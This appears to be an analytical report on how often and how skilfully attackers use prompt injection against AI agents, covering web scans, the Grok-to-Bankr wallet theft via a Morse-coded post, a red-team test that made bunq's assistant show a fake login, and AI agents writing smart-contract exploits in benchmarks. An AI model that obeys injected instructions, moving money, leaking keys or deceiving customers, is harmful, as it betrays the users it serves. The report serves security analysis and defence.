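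Many of the injections were pranks. Some website authors asked AI systems to add useful context to their summaries, while others promoted a business or tried to keep AI agents away. One page lured agents to a second page that streams endless text. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several were meant to make the agent delete all the files on its user's machine. Google thought the theft attempts were much less sophisticated than the promotional ones. One theft attempt was plainly a website author's experiment, and few if any used the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. One intricate promotional prompt seemed to come from an automated tool for search engine optimisation (SEO), the work of getting pages ranked higher.

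The researchers repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, malicious injections would triple in a year. But Google published the percentage without the counts, so readers can't tell whether the increase was due to chance. An increase from 25 to 33 could easily be chance, but one from 1,000 to 1,320 could not, unless a few people had copied the same text onto many pages.

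Common Crawl skips pages behind logins and sites that block crawlers, so the scan missed most social media. It also did not cover the emails and private documents that many agents read. Because the search began with familiar phrases, it would have missed injections that avoided them. The method therefore finds crude injections more easily than careful ones, and the low sophistication it found may partly reflect this.

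*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) provides counts for about the same time. The study covered 1.2 billion web addresses, roughly half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, plus finds from two services that scan for internet-connected machines. It confirmed 15,387 injections, some with more than one aim. Of these, 8,894 were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by demanding nonsense such as random numbers, 4,093 to protect personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets, and nine of those asked only for the AI system's own instructions.

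About four in five of the injections found in Common Crawl came from the websites' own operators. Most people who write hidden text for AI systems seem to want to disrupt them or drive them away. Like Google's scan, this study searched for known phrases, so it could miss injections that are worded differently.

### Reports from companies that sell protection

Forcepoint and Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, reached more alarming conclusions. Both companies sell security products, so they benefit if customers worry about these attacks.

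Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, describes a scam page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Text on the page told any AI system that checks advertisements to approve it. The attackers included 24 labelled attempts to give this instruction. Some used zero-size text or text far outside the visible screen, others repeated the instruction in several languages, and one stayed in code until the page had been open long enough for a first security scan to finish.

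This attack targeted a decision that attackers could profit from, since an approved advertisement brings in buyers. It took more work than anything Google described in its malicious category. But the attackers tried every known trick on one page, which suggests they didn't know which would work, and Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad checker in real use.

Unit 42 grades injections by the harm they would do if they succeeded, so it gives its highest grade, "critical", to a single line that tells an AI system to delete its database. Google found similar commands but took them less seriously. It thought they were unlikely to work and attributed most of them to pranksters and experimenters.

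Forcepoint published ten injections in the same week as Google's scan. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, one instructed agents to pay $5,000 through PayPal and included the link and the steps. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani took these details as a sign that the author meant it for immediate use. Sewani may be right about the intention, but the details are little evidence of skill, because anyone can write down an amount and a payment link in a minute.

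Forcepoint also found the same templates on several websites and thought this pointed to organised tools, but ordinary copying would also explain it. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, and very few of those were attempts at theft. Help Net Security reported that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

### Small decisions in large numbers

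Businesses can profit from injections without stealing anything. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 real companies, in fields that included finance, health and legal services. The companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Each button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, it may recommend the company weeks later. The instruction arrives in the user's own message, but the user didn't write it and probably never read it.

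Each recommendation is a small decision. In an example with invented figures, one extra mention earns a company 2 cents on average, and an assistant with a planted memory makes 50 extra mentions, so the capturable value is $1 per assistant. Nobody would study an individual victim for $1, but extra clicks on the button cost the company nothing. If 100,000 people click and the button plants the memory in one assistant in ten, the company earns $10,000.

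A company that does this gains through ordinary sales, so it doesn't need money mules. The need for mules is what makes stolen passwords so cheap. The company also needs little skill, since free software supplies the button. How much these companies gained is unknown. Microsoft, which sells both an AI assistant and security products, observed attempts but not sales. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

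Job applicants have a similar motive when an AI system screens their applications. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) cites a study that found hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés. The paper puts the rate on the open web at roughly 13 per million pages, so the résumé rate is more than 700 times higher. The comparison is rough, because every applicant wants a particular decision from the reader and most people who publish a web page don't, but that difference probably explains much of the gap.

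### Tools for sale

Criminals have begun to sell injection tools to each other. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, from July 2026, describes advertisements on closed forums for programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month. One program writes a meeting invitation with instructions in the agenda for the recipient's AI agent to upload financial data and then delete the instructions. The invitation can appear in the recipient's calendar before they accept it, so an agent that summarises the day's meetings may read it even if the recipient makes no mistake.

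Proofpoint, which also sells security products, calls these tools experimental and doubted whether an agent would process the hidden text in one of the PDF files. Underhill (2026) relayed the same findings in August in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

An advertisement shows that a seller hopes for customers, but not that the customers make money. A customer who pays $150 a month and earns $50 from each success needs three successes a month to cover the subscription.

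Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports on 16 underground forums that the security company Bitsight followed from February to August 2026. Combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting AI models to tools) rose by 67%. Some of those posts must be about agents that criminals use themselves. One seller, for instance, offers an agent that looks for weaknesses in other people's systems and runs on stolen accounts with AI companies. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the new interest is in attacking agents.

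### Google's forecast and a later count

Google expects these attacks to grow in scale and sophistication soon. Its case rests on the measured 32% rise and on reasoning about attackers' costs and benefits. Injections used to be exotic and difficult, and an AI system that fell for one often could not carry out the harmful action reliably. Newer systems can do more, which makes them more valuable targets. Attackers have also begun to automate their work with AI agents, which makes attacks cheaper.

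In the profit formula, G rises and c falls, so attacks become worthwhile on more targets. This is a good reason to expect more attacks, but a weaker reason to expect more sophisticated ones. A crude injection already takes almost no effort to write, so automation can't save much. Automation should help more when an attacker has to study a target first. The argument also omits the possibility that newer models resist injections better, which would lower p.

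The GitHub study by Nakibly and Babo partly tests the forecast. GitHub is a website where programmers store code and report faults. Many projects there use AI agents to sort the reports, which anyone with an account can write, and some of these agents hold passwords or can run commands. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million reports, proposed changes and comments, dating from August 2025 to September 2026, for text that GitHub hides from people but passes to agents. They looked for hidden text of any wording, not just familiar phrases.

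The search found 2,281 hidden messages to AI systems. Two thirds came from projects that were coordinating their own agents, and only 43 were attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. The researchers had every new bug report and proposed change from June to September 2026, and they found 15 attacks in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. Eleven of the June attacks came from one account, which tried on a single day to make other people's agents promote its projects. Without those, June had 4 attacks, the same as September, although the number of new items grew by 55% in between. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest change, but they show no surge. Nakibly and Babo work at Radware, a security company that would have had little reason to play down the threat.

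The attacks on GitHub were more careful than those on the web. More than half addressed a particular agent that the target project ran, and nine named the agent's tools or output fields, which the attackers must have looked up in the project's files. One fake bug report told an agent to copy a secret access key, encode it so GitHub would not mask it, and store it under a name that resembled the agent's normal output.

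Eight of those nine attacks date from June 2026 or later, but complete coverage also began that June, so the dates can't show whether attacks are becoming more sophisticated. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, since six of the 43 attacks sent data to services that researchers often use for tests. GitHub also differs from the open web. Testing Google's forecast directly would require repeating its scan on later snapshots and publishing the counts.

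### Why the attacks were crude

The simplest explanation is that most agents are of little use to a thief. Sewani, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, considers an AI that can only summarise pages low-risk and one that can make payments a high-impact target. Someone who plants text on a web page doesn't know which agents will read it or what they can do, so they have little reason to work carefully. On GitHub, an attacker can look up both. Of the 43 attacks there, 19 tried to steal secrets, and the most careful ones named the tools of a particular agent. The thefts from Bankr, an AI agent with access to wallets, are further evidence that thieves target agents that hold money. This explanation fits best because it accounts for both the careful attacks and the crude ones.

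Agents often ignored the instructions, which may also matter. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials with 13 models. Smaller models followed the instructions at most 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks on five models with simulated tools. The smallest and fastest model at least partly followed the instructions in eight of the attacks, and the other four models followed none. Such low success rates would discourage an attacker who has to prepare a separate attack for each target.

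Low success rates should not discourage a mass attacker. Spammers using the Storm botnet made one sale per 12.5 million messages. But spammers decide how many messages to send, whereas an attacker who hides instructions on a web page has to wait for suitable agents to visit.

SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the security company Zscaler found a website that offered a fake programming library and used SEO tricks to attract visitors. Hidden instructions on the site told agents to pay a "license fee" of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars in cryptocurrency. Zscaler suspected that the attacker kept the fee low to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. In Zscaler's tests, 4 of 26 models paid.

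If real agents had paid at that rate, about 15%, 18 visits by agents with money to spend would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one payment. Zscaler found some payments in the attacker's wallet, but none for the amount the page requested. Real agents may have been less likely to pay than the test agent. If not, the most likely explanation is that very few agents with money visited the page, which again suggests that there was little to steal.

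Serious attacks could also be happening where the scans didn't look. An attacker targeting one company would send it a document directly and leave nothing on the public web. Attackers can also skip injection and take the easier route of getting people to install malicious software for their agents. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET found a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. Help Net Security describes a campaign that spread malware through about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub projects, more than 800 of which posed as add-ons for AI agents. Once a victim installs the malware, the attacker no longer needs the agent to obey hidden text.

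There is less evidence that injections are widespread but undetected. Proofpoint, which has a commercial interest in finding them, had not seen attackers use text hidden from human readers regularly or at large scale. It speculated that criminals have little incentive to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. A few careful injections aimed at individual companies could still have gone unnoticed.

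## The thefts from Bankr, an AI agent with access to wallets

Unlike most of the agents that read hidden instructions on the web, Bankr's agent can make payments. Bankr is a service that trades and sends cryptocurrency for people who ask in ordinary language, for instance by tagging @bankrbot in a post on the social network X. In early May 2026, an attacker got the agent to transfer tokens worth about $174,000 out of a wallet that Bankr had set up for Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X.

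### How a chatbot's reply became a payment order

Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's explanation that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. That is normally the person who posts from the account, but Grok's account posts a chatbot's replies to members of the public, and nobody at xAI administered the wallet. Anyone who could get Grok to write an instruction to Bankr could therefore try to spend the money.

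A payment also needs a signature made with the wallet's private key, which is a secret number. Bankr said that it doesn't hold these keys. BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain* says that SlowMist, a security company that investigated the theft, described the wallet as custodial, which usually means that the service holds the keys. Either way, Grok had no keys, and the attacker didn't need any because Bankr's agent could get a payment signed.

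According to a report on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Grok's wallet had only a limited ability to make transfers without a Bankr Club Membership, a digital token that unlocks transfers, swaps and everything else Bankr offers. MEXC and BeInCrypto report that the attacker sent the token to Grok's wallet as a gift. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports only that the attacker identified it there before the theft. Both accounts could be true, since the attacker could have sent the token and then checked that it had arrived.

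The attacker then posted a message in Morse code, which Grok decoded in a public reply. The reply tagged @bankrbot and contained a plain English instruction to send 3 billion units of a token called DebtReliefBot (DRB). Bankr's agent treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens to the attacker over the Base blockchain. This was a prompt injection that passed through two AI systems. The attacker's post has since disappeared, so its exact wording is uncertain. CryptoSlate mentions reports that it contained other formatting tricks.

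Reports agree on the number of tokens but not on their value. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives $150,000 to $200,000, and SlowMist's figure was $174,570. At SlowMist's figure, one token was worth about six thousandths of a cent, so a price difference of a tiny fraction of a cent accounts for the whole range. These are market values, and the attacker may have received less, because selling billions of tokens at once tends to push the price down. According to Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*, the tokens were moved to a second wallet and sold almost immediately.

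### Permission to transfer

The membership did not add any DRB to Grok's wallet, but it changed how much of the balance a thief could take. For an agent that can pay, capturable value is roughly the smaller of two amounts:

capturable value = min(what the wallet holds, what the agent may send).

If a wallet holds $174,570, an attacker who fools the agent gets $100 when the agent may send only that much, and the full balance when it may send everything. Changing the permission hardly changes the stakes for the tokens' owner, since the wallet is worth the same to them in both cases.

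Owners usually raise this limit themselves when they want an agent to do more. If the attacker did send the pass, a stranger raised it in this case without asking for permission. SlowMist criticised Bankr for granting high-risk permissions merely because a membership was activated.

By August 2026, Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* listed default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 per day. Under those limits, stealing $174,570 from one wallet would have taken 350 days. The limits either did not exist in early May or did not apply to Grok's wallet, since the agent sent the 3 billion tokens in one transfer. An owner can also restrict payments to a list of approved recipients, but this is off by default.

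The attack took little work. The attacker had to know that membership unlocked transfers, that Bankr's agent followed Grok's instructions, and that Grok's wallet held money, which anyone can check on the public ledger. A free website can turn a sentence into Morse code. The attack didn't require malware, a stolen key or a flaw in the blockchain's code. Its most sophisticated feature was using one AI system to instruct another, and even that relied on the ordinary way people give Bankr orders on X. The Morse code may not have been necessary, since Grok might also have repeated a plain sentence if asked.

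### The safeguard that Bankr lost

Bankr had known about this weakness. After the theft, its pseudonymous developer, 0xDeployer, told users that an earlier version of the agent ignored all replies from Grok so that one language model could not pass injected instructions to another. Bankr did not carry this block over when it rewrote the agent, but has since added a stronger one.

It is easy to see how a rewrite could lose this kind of rule. A missing block doesn't stop anything that worked before, so customers don't complain as they would about a missing feature, and the first person to notice may be a thief. A test that sent the new agent an order from Grok's account and checked that it refused would have revealed the gap. The only explanation from inside the company is 0xDeployer's, and an oversight is less embarrassing than a decision to drop the rule, but it fits the rest of what happened.

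The rewrite made an attack easier without changing how much an attacker could take. Once the block was gone, a crude message was enough to take the whole DRB transfer. Before that, even a very elaborate message to Grok would have failed if Bankr's agent never read the reply.

Bankr also added a switch that stops an account's wallet from acting on replies on X. The switch helps owners who look after their wallets. No owner was looking after Grok's wallet, so it depended on protections that Bankr itself applied.

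### The loss from 14 wallets

On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its wallets. It locked its systems and promised to repay the losses, which The Merkle puts at at least $170,000. This was separate from the loss in early May, which was of a similar size but happened about two weeks earlier and affected fewer wallets.

Several reports attribute the second loss to the same cause as the first, but their evidence is weak. Yu Xian, a co-founder of SlowMist, posted on 20 May that the attack seemed to target the combination of Grok and Bankr's agent. He said this explanation came from a reply by the agent itself, @bankrbot. An AI agent's reply on X is not the result of an investigation, and the agent may have repeated what people had written about the earlier theft. The Merkle presents the explanation as Yu Xian's own analysis and also mentions Morse code, a detail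 that seems to come from the earlier theft.

The company's instructions to the affected users suggest that someone may have stolen their wallets' keys instead. According to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*, Bankr told them to create new seed phrases (the lists of words from which a wallet's keys are made) on clean devices and to scan their own devices for malware. That advice makes sense if the keys were stolen, but it wouldn't stop an agent from obeying the wrong chatbot. Bankr may only have been cautious, but until it publishes a cause, the second loss is not evidence about prompt injection.

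### A two-cent transfer to a bank customer

Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, has an AI assistant in its app that answers customers' questions about their accounts. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe how their security company, Blue41, tested it. Blue41 sent a customer €0.02 and wrote instructions to the assistant in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked for recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description and followed the instructions. It showed the customer a fake request to log in again, inside the bank's own app and with real details from the account.

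This was a controlled demonstration, and no thief is known to have used the method on bunq's customers. Blue41, which worked with the bank to fix the problem, benefits when other banks worry about their assistants. One successful demonstration also can't show how often the attack would work.

Bunq's existing filters against prompt injection caught a crude attempt with high confidence, so the testers wrote a message that looked like ordinary transaction data. This injection therefore probably took more care to write than the message that emptied Grok's wallet of its DRB. The assistant moved no money in the test, so a thief would still have had to get the customer to believe the false request and type in their details, and then get money out of the account before the bank stopped it.

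The accounts of the bank's 20 million customers certainly hold far more than Grok's wallet did, but what each AI could do with the money mattered more to an attacker. A thief who manipulates an agent with permission to pay can take the money in its wallet, whereas an agent with access only to information about a much larger fortune gives the thief just a chance to deceive the fortune's owner. Vissers and Van hamme similarly expect the risk to grow as assistants gain tools and access to account operations.

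As with the face checks in China, how elaborate the attack had to be depended on the defence. Getting past bunq's filters, in what was only a test, took a carefully written message. The thief who targeted Bankr could use a children's code because Bankr's agent had no working defence against Grok's replies.

### Does cryptocurrency make it worse?

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that cryptocurrency creates new kinds of danger when AI agents can use it. A bank can monitor, stop and reverse payments, and it can freeze accounts. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and none of them can do these things alone. Its addresses don't carry their owners' names. It also runs smart contracts, programs that pay out automatically once their conditions are met and that nobody can ordinarily change. Marino and Juels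 therefore think a mistaken or malicious agent could do harm that nobody can undo.

Much of their argument concerns agents that cause harm themselves, for example by launching a pyramid scheme, but it also applies to agents that thieves deceive. They mention AIxbt, an agent that sent an attacker $100,000 worth of the cryptocurrency ether after a command injection. They also mention Lobstar Wilde, an agent that sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip, with no attacker involved.

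Bankr's agent paid automatically because it was set up that way, not because it used cryptocurrency. A company could let an agent pay from a bank account without human approval, and Bankr could require a person to confirm each large transfer. Spending limits and lists of approved recipients also work on a blockchain, as long as they take effect before the wallet signs. The two kinds of money differ in what happens after a payment has gone to the wrong person.

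Most of the money stolen in May was reportedly returned, but nobody reversed the transfer, so the recovery does not contradict the argument about irreversible payments. The attacker had already sold the tokens and then made new payments in ether and a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. 0xDeployer put the returned share at 80%, and SlowMist at 80 to 88%, though AMBCrypto cautioned at the time that official statements had not fully verified the recovery.

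The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, said that the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had obtained his personal details. If so, the weak point in his plan was his anonymity, and Marino and Juels acknowledge that anonymity is imperfect. He had posted from an X account and used an address with a readable name attached. If he had been more careful, the owners might have been unable to find him or negotiate with him.

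The attacker kept between $21,000 and $35,000 at SlowMist's valuation. SlowMist treated this as an unofficial bug bounty, a reward that companies pay to people who report flaws, while the DRB group called the whole thing theft. A thief who expects a 50% chance of being discovered, and would return 80% if discovered, still expects to keep 60% of what they stole on average. Negotiated returns make such thefts less profitable, but an attack that costs almost nothing is still worthwhile unless a prosecution follows.

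Money stolen in other thefts is sometimes recovered, but not dependably. In its public list, SlowMist mentions money being recovered, frozen or blocked for only four of 20 recent incidents. After one of them, a $12.5 million theft, negotiators recovered about 15,000 of some 16,200 stolen coins. Qubic, a blockchain whose users lost about $1.3 million, halted its network and froze most of the funds, so payments can be stopped on some blockchains. The thieves in these cases exploited code or keys, not AI agents, and some entries may leave out later recoveries.

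An example with invented figures shows the separate effects of permissions and irreversible payments. Suppose an attacker sends €0.02 payments containing hidden instructions to customers who each have €5,000. One customer in ten asks the assistant about recent payments, and the assistant follows the hidden instructions half the time. If the assistant can only show a false login request, one customer in five is deceived by it. We also assume that banks recover 90% of stolen money and that stolen cryptocurrency is never recovered.

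| What the attacker fools | Chance of success | Money kept per success | Expected gain per transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank assistant that can only answer | 1% | €500 | €5 |
| Bank assistant that can pay | 5% | €500 | €25 |
| Cryptocurrency agent that can pay | 5% | €5,000 | €250 |

Letting the assistant make payments multiplies the gain by five because the thief no longer has to deceive the customer. Making the payments irreversible multiplies it by ten. Even the gain in the first row is far more than the two cents that the transfer costs, so an assistant that can only answer questions would still be worth attacking on a large scale. But the attacker would need the customers' account numbers and a bank account to send from, which the bank could close after the first complaints.

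A €50 limit on the cryptocurrency agent's payments would reduce the thief's expected gain in the last row to €2.50, half of what the thief gets through the assistant that can only answer questions. Attackers may respond by asking many agents for small sums, as on the website with the fake licence fee.

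## Smart contracts: attacks on programs whose contents have a known price

Bankr's agent had to interpret a message before it paid. A smart contract holds money and pays it out by fixed rules, without interpretation or human approval. For example, a lending contract might let anyone borrow up to 80% of the value of the cryptocurrency they deposit. If a programming error inflates that value, someone can borrow far more than the deposit is worth and never repay the loan.

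Smart contracts are useful evidence because researchers can measure both the stakes and the attack. Anyone can look up how much a contract holds and, in many cases, read its code, and the public ledger records the attack and the sum stolen. But smart contracts are automated programs without an AI model that an attacker could mislead, so they aren't evidence of how easily attackers fool AI systems.

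This openness removes several obstacles that protect other targets. Herley's attacker needed some outward sign of which victims were worth attacking, but a contract's balance is public. A thief can copy the blockchain to his own computer and rehearse until the attack works, so he doesn't have to guess his chance of success. The money is already in a form whose transfer no bank can reverse, so he can capture close to what the users stand to lose. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) puts the money in financial contracts of this kind at more than $111 billion and the losses from their flaws at more than $11 billion.

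### A benchmark made of past thefts

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. They worked in research programmes run by MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The cases came from DefiHackLabs, a public collection of code that reproduces past attacks. The researchers left out thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people because their agents could not repeat them.

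For each contract, an AI agent received the source code, the balances and a private copy of the blockchain from a particular moment. The agent had an hour to write a program that took money out of the contract, and it could test its attempts on the copy. It started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, so it never had to raise funds for an attack. An attempt succeeded if the agent gained at least 0.1 units overall.

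Ten models, with up to eight attempts each, exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took a simulated $550.1 million. The models may have read about the older thefts in their training data, so the 34 contracts that thieves attacked after that data ended are a better test. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, for up to $4.6 million in simulated funds.

Two contracts made up 92% of that sum, which leaves about $370,000 for the other 17, or an average of about $22,000 each. GPT-5 took $1.12 million from one of the two, called FPC, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from it because it was more thorough about draining every pool of money that the flaw exposed. So how much can be stolen depends partly on the attacker, even when the balance is public.

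Xiao and colleagues also report that the amount models stole in simulation doubled every 1.3 months over a year of new models. Two contracts supplied nearly all the money, so that rate mostly reflects when models first managed to exploit those two and is a poor guide to what attackers will earn. The share of contracts that models could exploit, which is less sensitive to outliers, rose from 2% to 56% in the same year.

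### Large thefts from simple mistakes

Xiao and colleagues examined 48 contracts that thieves had exploited since January 2025 to see whether bigger thefts went with more complicated contracts. They compared the money lost with the length of the code, the number of functions, the amount of branching and several other measures. The correlations ranged from −0.02 to −0.10, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one. The time between a contract's launch and the attack made no clear difference either. Thieves took $9.6 million from one contract, Resupply, about two hours after it became vulnerable on the public blockchain. As far as the researchers could tell, the size of a theft depended on how much money the contract held.

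Two thefts show that similar and about equally elementary mistakes in smart contracts can yield very different sums. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who made $8.6 million from the SafeMoon token in 2023 because a function for destroying tokens didn't check whose tokens it was destroying. In October 2025, someone took about $1,000 in fees from a much smaller contract because a function for paying out fees didn't check who was calling it.

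The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They measure how complicated the victim's code was, and a subtle attack can exploit a short program. With only 48 contracts, a measured correlation of −0.10 is compatible with a true one between about −0.37 and 0.19. The sample also includes only successful thefts. Owners of rich contracts probably pay for more checking, and the attacks that failed as a result are missing from the data. Still, if high stakes alone led to elaborate attacks, the largest thefts should look different from the small ones, and in this sample they don't. That fits the threshold described in the first section.

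Huang and colleagues measured something closer to attack sophistication by having an AI model rate 541 past thefts by how long the exploit would take to write. The model estimated under half an hour for 42% of them, between half an hour and two hours for 47%, and longer for 11%. These times don't include finding the flaw, which may have taken the thieves weeks. The amounts stolen were skewed, as ransomware payments are. The median theft brought in $49,000 and the average $2.1 million, because a single theft of $513 million accounted for almost half of the total.

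### The cost of looking

Giving an agent a contract with a known flaw leaves out most of a thief's expenses, because a thief also pays to search contracts that turn out to be sound. To measure that cost, Xiao and colleagues ran agents in October 2025 on 2,849 contracts with no known flaws, again using a copy of the blockchain. They selected these from 9.4 million contracts launched on one blockchain over six months, keeping only tokens with ongoing trading, public source code, and at least $1,000 available on exchanges.

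Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two flaws, together worth $3,694. One contract had a function that calculated the reward a token holder could expect from a transaction. Its programmer had left out the keyword that would have made it read-only, so every call also credited the caller with tokens. The agent called the function repeatedly and sold the tokens for about $2,500. The other flaw was in the fee contract, which let anyone name themselves as the recipient of a token's fees if its creator hadn't named one.

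GPT-5's pass over all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 a run. In the profit formula from the first section, N is 2,849, c is $1.22 and p is 2/2,849. Leaving out preparation and punishment,

break-even value = c/p = $1.22 × 2,849/2 ≈ $1,738.

The average flaw brought in $1,847, for a profit of $109. The second column below shows the result if each run cost a tenth as much and nothing else changed.

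| | Measured cost | One tenth of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per run | $1.22 | $0.12 |
| Cost of the whole scan | $3,476 | $348 |
| Break-even value of a flaw | $1,738 | $174 |
| Average profit per flaw | $109 | $1,673 |
| Profit from the whole scan | $218 | $3,346 |

Profit rises fifteenfold because it was so small to begin with. The larger effect is on which contracts are worth searching. Before they applied the $1,000 minimum, the researchers had 23,500 contracts on their list. At the lower price, an attacker could scan all of them for about $2,900, less than GPT-5's scan of 2,849 contracts cost. The same agent would be doing the same work on poorer targets, so the attacks wouldn't be more sophisticated.

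An attacker could also spend the saving on ten attempts per contract instead of one, but that would probably help less than it once did. On SCONE-bench, extra attempts increased the amount stolen less for the newest models than for models a year older. If that continues, cheaper scanning should mainly lead to more attacks on small contracts rather than more attempts on each contract.

A tenfold fall in cost is plausible. Xiao and colleagues report that newer Claude models processed 66% or 70% less text per successful exploit than models about six months older (they give both figures). At that pace, with prices per unit of text unchanged, the cost per successful exploit would fall tenfold in about a year. But this counts only successful runs, and most of a scan's cost comes from contracts where the agent finds nothing. Attackers can also choose a cheaper model. In tests by Huang and colleagues,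 Claude Opus 4.7 cost $4.45 per case and scored 42% on exploitation, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.37 and scored 37%.

The $109 figure deserves little weight because it rests on only two finds. Under the usual statistics for rare events, the true break-even value could be anywhere from about $480 to $14,000. If GPT-5 had missed the smaller flaw, the scan would have lost nearly $1,000. The figure also leaves out the work of building the agent and choosing the contracts.

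Other people were also looking for flaws. A real attacker used the fee flaw four days after the agents found it. An anonymous volunteer emptied the other contract and returned the money to its owners. An attacker who was beaten to half of such flaws would have spent $3,476 to earn $1,847.

### When both sides have the same scanner

Gervais and Zhou modeled this race. They had built an agent called A1 that reads a contract, writes an attack, runs it on a copy of the blockchain and revises it after each failure. In one test, A1 first tried to give itself permission to create new tokens, but the attempt failed. It then discovered that anyone could become the contract's owner, so it took ownership and created the tokens, but found no market for them. On its third try, it redeemed the tokens for about $3,900 through another contract in the same system. Across 36 past thefts and six AI models,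 A1 found working exploits for 26 of the thefts, worth $9.33 million in total, with 92% of that coming from a single theft.

In the model, an attacker and a defender scan the same contracts at the same cost, and each is equally likely to reach a flaw first. The attacker takes everything in the contract. The defender reports the flaw and collects a bounty. The expected profits per scan are

attacker: ρV/2 − c

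defender: ρbV/2 − c

where ρ is the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, V is the amount a thief could take, c is the cost of a scan, and b is the bounty as a share of V. Gervais and Zhou set c at $3, ρ at 0.1% and b at 10%. The attacker breaks even when V is 2 × $3/0.001 = $6,000, and the defender when it is ten times that, $60,000. If flaws are a hundred times rarer, the two values become $600,000 and $6 million.

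The gap comes entirely from b. If bounties paid the full value of the flaw, both sides would break even at $6,000. Gervais and Zhou think the difference would compound, because an attacker who steals $100,000 can pay for 33,000 more scans, while a defender who earns the $10,000 bounty can pay for only 3,300.

But the defender in this model is a freelancer who searches other people's contracts for a reward. An owner who scans their own contract before launch has far more to gain, because they protect all of V and have no rival yet. If a thief would otherwise have found the flaw, the owner breaks even at c/ρ = $3,000, half the attacker's break-even point. The attackers' advantage therefore depends on owners not scanning their contracts before launch.

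Many flawed contracts seem to go unrepaired. Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the developers of two flawed contracts, but one didn't answer and the other had left no contact details. Contracts often can't be repaired after launch. Only 153 of the 541 in Huang and colleagues' collection had a design that allows repairs.

Other assumptions affect the results less. The calculation assumes that one side always wins the race, whereas A1's best model succeeded in 54% of its runs. If both sides miss the same flaws, the attacker's break-even value rises to about $11,000. The calculation also leaves out hardware, human work and punishment. It assumes that 0.1% of contracts are flawed, which is close to the 0.07% that GPT-5 found in practice, although GPT-5 surely missed some.

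Delay matters too, but less than the paper's summary makes it seem. There, the chance of success falls from 86–89% if a scan starts at once to 6–21% if it starts a week late. But the first range is only the chance of finishing before a thief strikes, while the second also includes the chance that the model finds an exploit at all. If both figures include that chance, the best model's chance of success falls from 46.5% to 21%. In half of the cases that Gervais and Zhou could date, the flaw had been open to anyone for more than 24 days before a thief used it, even though the code and the balance were public.

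### Tests and thefts in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released EVMbench, which contains 120 flaws that people had found in auditing contests. The best agent detected 45.6% of the flaws, and agents exploited up to 72.2% of a selected subset. The benchmark's creators concluded that finding flaws is the main difficulty and exploiting them is comparatively easy.

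Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, checked this against 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, too late for any of the models to have read about them. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases the researchers could grade it on. Five agents then tried to turn each flaw into a profitable attack, with six hours per case and no hints, and all 110 attempts failed. Some agents gave up after several rejected transactions, while others didn't understand how the contract depended on other contracts or couldn't put the necessary loans, approvals and trades in the right order.

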